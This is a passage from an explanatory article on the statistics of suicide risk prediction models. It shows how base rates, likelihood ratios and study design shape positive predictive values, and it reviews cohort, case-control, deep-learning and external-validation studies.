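| Outcome within 90 days | Base rate | LR+ | PPV |
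|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt after a mental health visit | 0.62% | 9.2 | 5.4% |
| Attempt after a primary care visit | 0.26% | 9.9 | 2.5% |
| Death after a mental health visit | 0.027% | 9.6 | 0.26% |
| Death after a primary care visit | 0.015% | 8.6 | 0.13% |

A flag multiplies the odds by roughly nine in every row, but the PPVs differ by a factor of about 40, almost entirely because the base rates differ.

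### What a PPV of 50% would take

For a PPV of 50%, the positive likelihood ratio (LR+) would have to equal the inverse of the base odds. That is about 161 for suicide attempts after a mental health visit and about 3,700 for suicide deaths, but the models achieved 9 or 10.

Better sensitivity alone can't raise the PPV to 50%. If the model flagged all 618 visits that preceded an attempt and still made 4,730 false alarms, the PPV would be 11.6%. At the sensitivity of the 2018 models, reaching 50% for attempts would require specificity to rise from 95.2% to about 99.7%, which would cut false alarms from 4,730 to 270. For deaths, specificity would have to rise from 95.0% to about 99.99%, which would allow only 13 false alarms among nearly 100,000 visits.

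The threshold also limits the PPV. A clinic that flags 5,000 visits when only 618 come before an attempt will raise at least 4,382 false alarms, even if its model ranks every visit perfectly. The highest possible PPV at that threshold is 618 / 5,000, or 12.4%, for attempts and 0.54% for deaths. The model's PPV of 5.4% for attempts is therefore rather better than it looks, at a bit under half of the maximum.

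### Why a high AUC does not help

An AUC of 0.851, or 85% of pairs ranked correctly, sounds as though it should be good enough. But a clinic doesn't compare visits in pairs. It has to pick out 618 visits from among 99,382 others, and if a visit before an attempt loses 14.9% of its comparisons on average, then about 14,800 visits without an attempt score higher than it does. (This is an average over a very wide spread, since the model placed 270 of the 618 in the top 5,000.)

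The AUC also does not depend on the base rate. It compares one visit from each group, regardless of group size, so doubling the number of visits without an attempt would leave it unchanged but roughly halve the PPV. This is why the 2018 model for deaths could have a slightly higher AUC than the model for attempts (0.861 against 0.851) but a PPV about 20 times lower.

### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to get a higher PPV is to flag fewer visits. For 100,000 mental health visits, the published results of Simon and colleagues imply:

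| Visits flagged | Flagged before an attempt | False alarms | Missed before an attempt | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 64 | 436 | 554 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 896 | 514 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 270 | 4,730 | 348 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 360 | 9,640 | 258 | 6 |
| 25,000 | 489 | 24,511 | 129 | 3 |

The positive likelihood ratio rises with the threshold because the highest scores are the strongest evidence. Even so, only about 13% of the 500 highest-scoring visits come before an attempt, and the model misses nine-tenths of the visits that do.

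When a clinic moves its threshold from the top 5% of visits to the top 1%, it removes 4,000 flags, 166 of which were correct. It avoids 3,834 false alarms but stops following up patients whose risk, at 4.2%, is nearly seven times the average. Moving from the top 5% to the top 10% adds 5,000 flags, of which 90, or 1.8%, are correct. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on what the clinic does with a flag. Phoning 55 people to reach one who will attempt suicide may be reasonable, but admitting 55 people to hospital is not.

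### Waiting longer

How much the length of the window matters is clear from *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, published in 2025. The researchers trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) on veterans leaving a psychiatric hospital and asked it to predict suicide deaths over four periods. At each one they flagged the top 5%:

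| Period after discharge | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 41% | 0.19% |
| 30 days | 37% | 0.39% |
| 90 days | 34% | 0.82% |
| 180 days | 45% | 1.63% |

Sensitivity stayed in the same range from the first row to the last, but the PPV grew more than eightfold, mostly because more of the veterans had died by then.

The PPV is also low for attempts, because they are rare. Shortreed and colleagues found that an attempt followed 0.27% of mental health visits within 30 days and 0.65% within 90 days. With an LR+ of 9.2 for both periods, the PPV would be 2.4% at 30 days and 5.7% at 90 days.

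Simon and colleagues chose 90 days partly because the help a health system might offer, such as more frequent appointments, usually takes weeks or months to deliver.

### Scoring a higher-risk group: the Swedish study

The remaining way to raise the PPV is to score patients among whom attempts are more common. Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues (2020) did this in *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, using 541,300 psychiatric visits by 126,205 patients aged 18 to 39 in Sweden in 2011 and 2012. About 11% of the visits were hospital stays and 22% were unplanned. A suicide attempt or suicide death followed 3.7% of the test visits within 90 days, six times the American rate for attempts.

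The Swedish study had a slightly higher AUC than the American ensemble. Every Swedish resident has a personal identity number, which let the researchers link health records to other national registers and build 425 predictors. They trained an elastic net, a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting (a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it), and averaged their predictions. They assigned whole patients, not single visits, to either the training set or the test set, so no patient appeared in both, as could have happened in the 2018 study.

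The top 5% of test visits had a PPV of 34.9%, against 5.4% in the 2018 study, with a sensitivity of 47.2%.

Most of the increase in PPV from the American 5.4% to the Swedish 34.9% comes from the higher base rate among the Swedish patients, and only a small part comes from the registers or the algorithms. The Swedish LR+ was about 14, which is better than the American 9.2. By the odds formula, an LR+ of 14 at the American base rate gives a PPV of 8%, while an LR+ of 9.2 at the Swedish base rate gives 26%.

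Chen and colleagues also found that a model using only age, sex, diagnoses and prescriptions had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.88 for the full model, which suggests that the extra data added little. The four algorithms performed almost equally well on their own, and accuracy had stopped rising as the researchers added training visits, so they concluded that further gains would need more informative predictors or more powerful models.

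They also published results at a dozen thresholds, which show how far the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity can go in a high-risk group:

| Visits flagged | Sensitivity, 90 days | PPV, 90 days | Sensitivity, 30 days | PPV, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 10.0% | 74.2% | 12.8% | 44.9% |
| Top 2% | 27.7% | 51.2% | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| Top 5% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 52.9% | 18.7% |
| Top 10% | 62.1% | 23.0% | 67.7% | 12.0% |
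| Top 20% | 77.4% | 14.3% | 80.7% | 7.1% |

A PPV above 50% is therefore possible, but the model then misses 72% of the visits that came before an attempt or death. The 30-day columns again show the effect of the window. The 30-day model had a slightly higher AUC (0.89) and higher sensitivity at every threshold, but its PPVs were about half to three-fifths as high, because 1.8% of visits were followed by an event within 30 days, compared with 3.7% within the longer window.

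The 74% is a share of visits, and the share of flagged people who go on to attempt suicide could be quite different. The top 0.5% of the test set is about 540 visits, and many of them may come from a fairly small number of patients who harm themselves repeatedly and see clinicians often, since recent self-harm was among the strongest predictors.

The outcome also combined attempts and deaths, and nearly all of the events were non-fatal. Only 95 of the 108,276 test visits were followed by a suicide death within 90 days. Even if the model had ranked all 95 in the top 5% of visits by predicted risk, the PPV for death would have been 1.8%.

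A higher base rate can give even a modest flag a high PPV. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) studied emergency department patients and reported PPVs of about 30% over one month and 45% over six months, each only about twice the base rate. In the 2018 outpatient study, the PPV for suicide attempts was almost nine times the base rate but still only 5.4%. Spittal and colleagues calculated that a flag with an LR+ of 10 has a one-year PPV of 0.1% for suicide in the general population and 66% for repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm.

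### Attempts that never reach the records

Health records miss some suicide attempts. An unrecorded attempt can make a correct flag look like a false alarm but never the reverse, so missing attempts can only make the measured PPV too low. They can make measured sensitivity too high or too low.

Suppose that clinics recorded only half of the attempts in the 2018 study, so that the true number of visits before an attempt was 1,236 per 100,000 and not 618. Two extreme cases show the range:

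- If the missing attempts are spread evenly, the model flagged 540 of the 1,236 visits. The true PPV is 10.8% and sensitivity is still 43.7%.
- If all the missing attempts were among unflagged patients, the PPV is still 5.4%, but sensitivity falls to 21.8%.

In the first case, the true PPV could be a good deal higher than the published one. Of the high school students surveyed in 2023 who reported an attempt, only about one in five had needed medical treatment. If health systems recorded one attempt in five, and missed attempts at the same rate among flagged and unflagged patients, the PPV for any attempt would be about 27%. That is probably too high for these patients, who were already seeing clinicians, and even at 27%, nearly three in four flags would be false alarms.

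Wrongly recorded attempts have the opposite effect and make the PPV look too high. Simon and colleagues estimated that up to 20% of the self-harm codes were wrong. If 20% were wrong among both flagged and unflagged visits, the PPV would drop from 5.4% to 4.3%. Counting self-harm without intent to die also raises the PPV, and may have made the Swedish figure too high. But Chen and colleagues left out self-harm recorded at planned visits, because most of these were follow-up appointments for an earlier attempt, and this may have made the Swedish figure too low.

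Suicide deaths are harder to miss than attempts, though Simon and colleagues note that medical examiners may fail to identify up to a quarter of them. If the missed deaths were spread evenly, correcting for them would raise the PPV for death from 0.26% to at most about 0.35%, which is too small an increase to change the conclusion for deaths.

### Pokorny's study of veterans

Psychiatrists ran into this problem long before machine learning. For *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Alex Pokorny followed 4,800 men admitted consecutively to the psychiatric wards of a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. Staff rated them on a wide range of scales, including most of the measures earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Many items correlated with later suicides and attempts, but every method Pokorny tried failed to identify the particular men who would die.

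Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) report in *Pokorny's complaint* that Pokorny rated 803 men as high risk based on a combination of risk factors.

| | Died by suicide within five years | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The PPV was 3.7%, and more than half of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. Pokorny thought missing half of them would be acceptable if the test raised no false alarms. He considered the method unworkable because it meant labeling up to a quarter of patients as future suicides when only 1% to 5% would die that way.

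If 500 of every 100,000 people died by suicide, an imaginary instrument with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% would correctly identify 495 of them and wrongly flag 995 others, a positive predictive value of 33%. No real instrument for predicting suicide comes close to that accuracy.

Pokorny's flag had an LR+ of about 2.7, well below the 9.6 of the 2018 model for deaths. Part of the improvement is real, and part comes from flagging 5% of visits instead of 17% of patients. Yet the flagged groups died by suicide at fairly similar rates, about 750 per 100,000 a year in Pokorny's high-risk group and about 1,050 in the 2018 model's top 5% of mental health visits. The rates were similar because Pokorny started with psychiatric inpatients, whose average risk was more than twice that of the outpatients in the 2018 study.

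Nielssen and colleagues argue that every prospective study since 1983 has found much the same thing. In a study of 1,906 patients with mood disorders, the researchers' model flagged none of the 46 who died by suicide as high risk. A machine-learning model for US Army soldiers leaving psychiatric hospitals did far better. The 5% of soldiers it ranked as highest risk had 22 times the suicide risk of the rest, but only 1.3% of them died by suicide in the following year, and nearly half of the suicides were outside that group.

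*A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* (Cockburn and Large, 2025) compares Pokorny's results with those of OxSATS, an 11-item calculator for people who come to an emergency department after self-harm. At a threshold of 2% predicted risk, OxSATS had a sensitivity of 43%, a specificity of 81% and a PPV of 2.5%, against Pokorny's 45%, 84% and 3.7%. The sensitivities and specificities are close. But the PPV of OxSATS covers 12 months and Pokorny's covers five years, so the patients flagged by OxSATS had a much higher rate of death per year.

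### The 2019 review and its simulation

In the systematic review *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) searched four databases up to August 2018 and screened 7,306 abstracts. They included only cohort studies, in which suicide attempts and deaths are as rare as they are in real life. The 17 studies they kept described 64 models and covered more than 14 million people in five countries. The reviewers rated the quality of the research as generally high.

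Most of the models had an overall classification accuracy of at least 0.80, but most also had a positive predictive value of 1% or lower for suicide death.

The reviewers then simulated health systems using such models, with whole-population suicide rates as the base rate. The PPV remained very low under a variety of assumptions and, according to Chen and colleagues, even with near-perfect sensitivity and specificity. The odds formula shows why. If Pokorny's imaginary 99% instrument were used on the mental health patients of the 2018 study, where 27 visits in 100,000 came before a death, its PPV for death within 90 days would be 2.6%. If it were used on the American public, with about 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, its one-year PPV would be 1.4%.

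Belsher and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use and that their "accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0." The accuracy claim is true of PPVs for suicide deaths, but a PPV of 0.26% is also about ten times the base rate, which may matter more to a health system deciding whom to call first. The claim fits attempts much less well. The reviewers recommended that future research concentrate on more common outcomes such as attempts, and the Swedish model a year later showed how much higher the PPV can be for a more common outcome.

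Even *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, which defends the newer tools, accepts that the PPV for an outcome as rare as suicide will be low at any threshold. It disagrees with Belsher and colleagues about how high the PPV has to be before acting on a flag does more good than harm.

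## Why some studies report much higher accuracy: case-control designs, clinical notes and deep learning

Some studies report PPVs of 80% or 90% for suicide attempts, compared with about 5% in the large outpatient studies. Most of the gap comes from how the researchers chose their samples. If they decide how many people with and without an attempt to include, they set the base rate, which strongly affects the PPV.

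### A sample in which most people had attempted suicide

Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) found 5,543 adults with a diagnosis code for self-injury in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Two team members, both suicide researchers, read the records and confirmed a non-fatal suicide attempt in 3,250 patients, who became the cases. Another 1,917 became the controls because their injury was accidental, they had not intended to die, or there was too little evidence to tell whether they had intended to die. The team excluded the remaining 376, who had died by suicide.

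A random forest then learned to tell the cases from the controls. With each case's record cut off 365 days before the attempt, it gave these results:

| | Suicide attempt | No confirmed attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,194 | 802 | 3,996 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 1,115 | 1,171 |
| Total | 3,250 | 1,917 | 5,167 |

The PPV was 79.9% (3,194 of the 3,996 people flagged), but 62.9% of the sample were cases, so a model that flagged everyone would have had a PPV of 62.9%. Sensitivity was 98.3% and specificity only 58.2%, which gives an LR+ of about 2.3. That is a quarter of the LR+ of the 2018 outpatient model, whose PPV was 5.4%.

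Suppose the same model scored 100,000 patients, 0.63% of whom go on to attempt suicide. That is a hundredth of the share in the Vanderbilt sample and close to the rate after mental health visits in the 2018 study. The model would flag 619 of the 630 patients who attempt suicide and about 41,600 of those who don't, so its PPV would be 1.5%. To keep the PPV at 80%, specificity would have to rise to 99.84%.

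This conversion probably understates the model's accuracy somewhat, because Walsh and colleagues deliberately chose controls who resembled the cases. Ordinary patients would be easier to rule out, so specificity in a clinic would probably be higher than 58%. Even so, the published figure of 79% to 80% is almost no guide to how likely a flagged patient there would be to attempt suicide. Ribeiro said in *Machine Learning Might Help Identify Those Most At Risk of Suicide*, an Association for Psychological Science article for the public, that the algorithm "funnels our attention to the folks who are most likely to attempt suicide", but at the specificity the team measured, it would flag about 42% of all patients.

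### Easy controls and known dates

The choice of controls also changes the AUC, which the base rate does not affect. Walsh and colleagues repeated their analysis using 12,695 randomly chosen hospital patients with no recorded suicide attempt as controls. The AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for records cut off seven days before the attempt, and from 0.80 to 0.86 for records cut off 720 days before. The cases and the algorithm were the same, so the whole gain came from an easier comparison. The researchers expected this and based their main results on the harder comparison.

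Other teams have reported only easy comparisons. A Turkish study reviewed by Spittal and colleagues compared people who came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy controls. It had 218 participants and a PPV of 83.5%. Distinguishing these two groups is easier than identifying the one psychiatric outpatient in 160 who will attempt suicide.

A subtler problem is that Walsh and colleagues counted back from the known date of an attempt. Their seven-day model used records that stopped a week before the attempt, but a clinic can't know which week that is, so it also has to score patients in all the weeks when no attempt is near. The finding that prediction improved as the attempt approached may be right, but it does not show how accurate a seven-day forecast would be.

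The cut-off dates may also have helped the model tell cases from controls in a way that had nothing to do with risk. A control's record ran until a set time before the last visit, so it could still contain the self-injury code that had put the patient in the study. For the 58% of cases with no earlier attempt on record, the code for the attempt came after the cut-off, so the model did not see it.

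The team's correction for overfitting may also have raised the AUC. They trained the forest on all the patients, built 100 more forests on random resamples, and measured how much worse each did on the original data than on its own resample. They then subtracted the average drop from the first forest's AUC. About 63% of the original patients turn up in any such resample, so each forest was partly tested on patients it had learned from. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) checked this method on a random forest that predicted suicide deaths after 9.6 million mental health visits. The corrected AUC was 0.88, but the forest's AUC on visits from later years was 0.81. Ordinary cross-validation came much closer, at 0.83. Vanderbilt's sample was far smaller and attempts were not rare in it, so the error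 there could be larger or smaller.

### A half-and-half test in 2026

Park and Lee (2026), in *Identifying minimal risk factors for adolescent suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, report PPVs of 83% to 91%. They used a national survey of 90,813 South Korean adolescents, of whom 2,191 (2.4%) said they had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. Their smallest model uses answers to four questions, on sadness, loneliness, anxiety and stress.

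Before testing the models, Park and Lee balanced the data with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial members of the smaller group by blending real ones that resemble each other. Researchers often do this to training data, because an algorithm trained on very few cases tends to miss them. Park and Lee also balanced the validation data. If they made the two groups equal in size, as the published PPVs imply, about 39 of every 40 "attempts" in the balanced data were artificial.

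The four-answer model had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 83.3%, so its LR+ is 5.0. In a sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, the base odds are 1 to 1 and the odds after a flag are 5 to 1, which gives the published PPV of 83%. Among the real adolescents, the base odds were about 1 to 40, so the PPV would be 11%. The same correction lowers the PPV of the model with all eight predictors from 91% to 19%. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because a case made by blending two real ones is likely to be easier to recognise than a new one.

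In the same questionnaire, the adolescents reported how they felt and whether they had already attempted suicide, so this is not a forecast.

Many studies in this field "predict" suicide attempts that patients have already made. In the review *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations*, 41 studies (51%) used attempts from any time in a patient's past, and only 16 followed patients to see who would make an attempt. *Integrating thyroid function and psychometric profiles for lifetime suicide-attempt risk stratification* reports an AUC of 0.962 for past attempts in patients with bipolar disorder. The paper warns that the biological measurements may be consequences of suicidal behaviour and that clinicians should not use the model for individual patients until it has been validated prospectively.

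### What 53 studies show together

Spittal and colleagues searched for all studies up to April 2025 that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They excluded self-reported attempts, which would rule out a survey like the Korean one. The 53 studies they included covered 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Thirty-six were cohort studies and 17 were case-control studies.

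They pooled the results separately by outcome and design:

| Outcome | Design | Estimates | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | Base rate used | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 2.1% | 16% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 2.1% | 17% |
| Suicide | Cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Either | Cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 1.6% | 9% |

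For self-harm, the case-control studies had a much higher AUC than the cohort studies and found nearly twice the share of cases. Yet the PPVs are nearly equal, because Spittal and colleagues calculated both using the cohorts' base rate of 2.1%. Seven of the 13 case-control studies had PPVs of about 80% or more in their own samples.

For an algorithm with an LR+ of 10, the reviewers' one-year PPVs range from 0.1% for suicide in the general population to 66% for repeat self-harm among people treated in hospital for self-harm. In the latter group, the PPV for suicide is 17%. The reviewers doubt that a clinic would ever see the highest figures, because clinicians need to know who is in danger over the next few days or weeks. Among patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% return to hospital after self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even an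 LR+ of 20 gives a PPV of 30%.

The quality of the research was poor. Spittal and colleagues judged three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. Only 19 explained how they had handled missing data. The reviewers concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for clinical use, even though studies like these, if anything, tend to overstate accuracy.

### Where the 6% for suicide comes from

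A pooled PPV of 6% for suicide is about 20 times the 0.26% that Simon and colleagues found in 2018. The LR+ is nearly the same for both estimates, so the difference comes from the base rate, which was assumed to be 0.7% for the pooled PPV and was 0.027% in the 2018 study.

Spittal and colleagues got 0.7% by averaging the share of participants who died by suicide across the 12 cohort estimates, but four of the estimates raise that average. An Iranian study followed people who had already attempted suicide, 8.4% of whom died by suicide. Two Danish studies used a case-cohort design, which adds a random sample of the population to the people who died, so deaths made up 5.0% and 4.7% of their samples. A Canadian study that the reviewers classed as a cohort also compared people who had died by suicide with controls from the general population, and its share was 0.8%. The cohort figure is therefore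 partly inflated in the same way that the reviewers criticise in case-control studies. Using the 2018 base rate instead of 0.7%, an LR+ of 9.9 gives a PPV of 0.27%.

One row in their list of studies also appears to be wrong. It gives a sensitivity of 39.2%, a specificity of 100.0%, an LR+ of 853.5 and a PPV of 13.9% for the forest that Coley and colleagues tested on later visits. Coley and colleagues report that 710 of the 3,754,137 visits came before a suicide, so a sensitivity of 39.2% means about 278 correct flags. For those to be 13.9% of all flags, the model must have flagged only about 2,000 visits. But the strictest threshold in the Coley paper is the 99th percentile, which flags roughly 37,500. Even if all 710 visits were among them, the PPV would be 1.9%.

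A PPV of 0.139%, a hundredth of the printed figure, would fit. The model would then have flagged about 200,000 visits, or 5.3% of the total, as expected with the 95th-percentile threshold that Spittal and colleagues preferred. The LR+ would be about 7, which is also the median of the other 11 estimates for suicide (range 1.8 to 13.1). The error probably raised the pooled LR+ somewhat, but a lower LR+ would strengthen the reviewers' argument.

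### Whether machine learning predicts better

Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues (2024), in *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction*, cite the Vanderbilt study as evidence that machine learning beats conventional methods. There, the random forest had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84 and logistic regression 0.66 to 0.68. But the regression had no penalty and used the same long list of predictors as the random forest. With only about 5,000 patients, such a model easily picks up coincidences. Shortreed and colleagues tested regressions with a LASSO penalty on millions of visits, and their AUCs came within 0.010 of the best ensemble's.

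Comparing algorithms across studies is also unreliable. Ehtemam and colleagues found AUCs between 0.54 and 0.97 in 41 studies and describe the range as differences between algorithms. But the studies had between 159 and nearly 14 million participants and included trials, surveys and cohorts, so the range mostly reflects who the participants were and what the researchers were predicting.

Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021) compared types of suicide prediction model in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*. They collected 102 models from 86 papers, covering 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. The odds ratio (the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the lower-risk group) was 7.7 for all models, 11.6 for machine learning and 4.7 for clinicians' judgement. The estimates were very uncertain (6.0 to 22.3 for machine learning, 2.1 to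 10.9 for clinicians), and the differences between types of model were not statistically significant.

The machine-learning models used an average of 26 risk factors, and the other statistical models used 6.5. Among the other models, those with more factors did no better than those with fewer. When Corke and colleagues considered machine learning and the number of factors together, neither had a clear independent effect. Odds ratios were higher in controlled studies than in cohort studies, and higher in studies that counted clinic contacts than in those that counted people.

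The analysis also favored machine learning, because Corke and colleagues measured how well models fitted the data used to build them and left out the later validation stage. This most helps models with many factors, which can more easily fit chance patterns in the data. Machine learning may have a real advantage, but the study didn't establish one. The PPV for suicide in its 36 cohort studies was 2.8%.

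Accuracy looks higher in reviews of adolescents. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) pooled 42 studies and found an AUC of 0.84 and a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts. The AUC is about the same as Penfold and colleagues found for American teenagers with the 2018 model. The sensitivity is three times higher than theirs after mental health visits, but they flagged only about 5% of visits, and any model can find 80% of attempts if it flags enough people. Only five of the 42 studies tested their model on outside data.

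### Deep learning on coded records

A neural network did barely better than the 2018 regression in the seven health systems, but other teams have tried different networks on different patients.

The network in *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* estimated the risk of an attempt over the following year. Its AUC was 0.792 on past records and 0.769 on patients followed forward in time, both lower than the 2018 regression's. People in its "very high risk" category attempted suicide at 60 times the average rate. But Spittal and colleagues list the model with a PPV of 10.1% and a sensitivity of 6.9%, so the category included about one in 14 of the people who made an attempt.

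The evidence of an advance is stronger for TransformEHR, the model that Yang and colleagues tested in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*. It had an LR+ of 12.3 and a PPV of 1.6% over 180 days. In 2020, another team built an ensemble of more conventional algorithms for the same kind of patients, which had an LR+ of 4.4 and a PPV of 1.2% over a full year. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different samples and time windows.

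### Clinical notes and language models

Doctors' notes describe the break-ups, debts and states of mind that diagnosis codes leave out, so they are the most promising source of new information. Studies that use them report some of the highest PPVs in the field, but mostly in small case-control samples. The table recalculates the PPV of five studies listed by Spittal and colleagues at the 0.62% base rate of the 2018 mental health visits. The 2018 model, a regression on coded data, had an LR+ of 9.2 and a PPV of 5.4%.

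| Model | Patients | Share with self-harm | LR+ | Reported PPV | PPV at a 0.62% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on psychiatric notes, Spain, 2025 | 778 | 18.0% | 30.5 | 87.0% | 16% |
| Text analysis of notes, UK, 2019 | 4,235 | 20.0% | 6.3 | 61.0% | 3.8% |
| Text analysis with boosted trees, US, 2021 | 11,079 | 8.8% | 3.2 | 23.2% | 2.0% |
| Deep neural network, US, 2020 | 342 | 50.9% | 6.1 | 86.4% | 3.7% |
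| Neural network for irregularly timed records, US, 2024 | 170,238 | 0.1% | 13.7 | 1.6% | 7.9% |

The American network from 2024 had by far the lowest published PPV and the second-highest LR+. It was the only one of the five whose published test used a cohort. The 2020 network would do worse than the 2018 regression, despite a published PPV of 86%.

The Spanish language model, Guardian-BERT, stands out even after the correction. (BERT is a type of language model that reads a whole passage at once and is usually much smaller than a chatbot.) If its LR+ of 30.5 held up in an ordinary clinic, one flag in six would be correct, three times the rate of the 2018 model. But the estimate depends on about 140 patients who had harmed themselves and about 19 false alarms among the rest, so a few more false alarms would lower it considerably. The comparison group was at least realistic, since it consisted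 of a psychiatry department's other patients.

Notes also carry a greater risk than codes of revealing the outcome to the model. A note written on the day of an attempt describes it, and later notes refer back to it. Unless the researchers cut off every record well before the event, a model can score very highly by detecting an attempt that has already happened. A convincing test would use a cohort with its natural base rate, a strict cut-off date and patients the model had never seen, and would compare the result with a simple regression on the same people. Among the 53 studies, which run to April 2025, Guardian-BERT is the only model listed as a language model of this kind, and it was tested in a case-control study.

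### What the codes leave out

The best argument for reading the notes comes from *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* (Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how many US veterans had a history of self-harm that clinicians had written down but never coded. The study used a random quarter of the veterans with at least two years in the Veterans Health Administration's records between 1999 and 2019. Of the roughly 1.33 million people in this sample, only 24,625 (1.85%) had a self-harm code.

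Kumar and colleagues treated the veterans without a self-harm code as a mixture of people who had and had not self-harmed, whereas an ordinary classifier would assume that none of them had. They used an algorithm, PULSNAR, to estimate how many of the uncoded veterans resembled the coded ones. PULSNAR allows for the possibility that some kinds of self-harm, such as the most severe, are coded more often than others.

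The researchers then checked the estimate by hand. They picked 97 uncoded veterans, one at each percentage point of estimated probability from 1% to 97%. Four reviewers searched the veterans' charts for evidence of self-harm, and a psychiatrist reviewed the findings for each case. The algorithm had predicted about 48 histories of self-harm, but the charts showed 39. After scaling the probabilities down to match, the researchers estimated that 6.2% of uncoded veterans had a documented history. The codes therefore captured 23.4% of all documented histories, with an uncertainty interval of 17.8% to 31.5%.

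The whole correction depends on those 97 charts, and the algorithm was not good at telling which individuals had a history (its AUC against the reviewers was 0.68). The definition was also broad enough to include self-harm without intent to die, and some of the attempts happened before the person enrolled with the veterans' system.

Some of the causes are specific to veterans' hospitals. They receive money per enrolled patient, not per service, so they have less reason to code everything, and staff record suicidal behaviour on separate standard forms. Coders at any hospital also have to specify the intent behind an injury, and when the notes are unclear, they often record it as an accident.

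Missing codes make some correct flags look like false alarms. They also leave most of these histories out of a model that reads only codes, although a past attempt is one of the strongest predictors it could have. The 2018 model's PPV would be about 27% if codes captured one in five attempts. The 23.4% capture rate is close to one in five, but the 27% estimate doesn't carry over, because Kumar and colleagues counted lifetime histories rather than new attempts, and the 2018 study used health systems with reliable coding.

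Self-injury codes are also given to some patients who did not attempt suicide. At Vanderbilt, the reviewers confirmed a suicidal act, fatal or not, in only 65% of the patients with a self-injury code. A model trained on unchecked codes is therefore partly learning to predict accidents and self-harm without intent to die. Walsh and colleagues' careful labelling is a strength of their study, and a cohort study could use it without the case-control design.

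Some of the veterans' charts ran to more than 500,000 lines, and a reviewer needed between 25 minutes and two hours to read each chart, even with search tools. In 11 of the 39 charts that showed self-harm, at least one of the four reviewers missed it. A clinician with a few minutes before an appointment is likely to miss more, so software that finds past attempts in the notes could be useful even if it can't predict future ones.

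## Tests in new hospitals, later years and different groups of patients

Researchers tested most of the models discussed so far on patients from the same health systems that supplied the training data. A hospital that wants to adopt a published model needs to know whether it will work on its own patients, and tests at new hospitals have given very mixed results. One set of published weights had an AUC of 0.81 at one new site and 0.67 at another.

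### Why a model can fail when it moves

A model's weights partly reflect how local clinicians fill in records. Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, trained the same kind of model separately in five health systems and got very different weights for the same diagnosis. One code for bipolar disorder was associated with 7.5 times the odds of a suicide attempt at Partners HealthCare in Boston but only 0.9 times the odds at the University of Texas in Houston, so the Boston weight would be wrong in Houston. Bipolar disorder presumably raises the risk in Houston too, so the two systems probably use the code differently, or the Houston figure rests on few patients.

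Patients go to other hospitals, so one hospital's records can miss both predictors and attempts. Over time, clinics adopt new codes, questionnaires and prevention programmes. Barak-Corren and colleagues had to drop a sixth hospital partly because it switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 during the study. The PPV also changes if the new hospital has a different base rate, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

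The model itself can fail in two ways. In a ranking failure, it puts the wrong patients at the top, and the AUC falls. The hospital then needs new weights or better data. In a calibration failure, the order is right but the probabilities are wrong, and a hospital can fix that with a few months of its own results. The usual method is to fit a line to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

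corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

As long as b is positive, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. Poor calibration matters most to a clinic that flags everyone with a predicted risk above a fixed level, such as 5%, because the clinic may flag nobody or half its patients.

### One method, refitted in five health systems

Barak-Corren and colleagues moved a method and not a model. They sent the same computer code to Partners, where the team had built its 2017 model, and to four other systems. Each site trained a naive Bayes classifier on half of its patients and tested it on the other half. The study covered 3.7 million patients, of whom 39,162 had a code for a first suicide attempt. These were the results at a threshold that left 90% of the other patients unflagged:

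| Health system | Patients with an attempt | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners HealthCare, Boston | 1.0% | 0.73 | 36% | 4% |
| Boston Medical Center | 1.7% | 0.74 | 39% | 6% |
| Wake Forest, North Carolina | 1.3% | 0.71 | 33% | 4% |
| University of Texas, Houston | 0.6% | 0.76 | 39% | 2% |
| Boston Children's Hospital | 0.34% | 0.72 | 37% | 1% |

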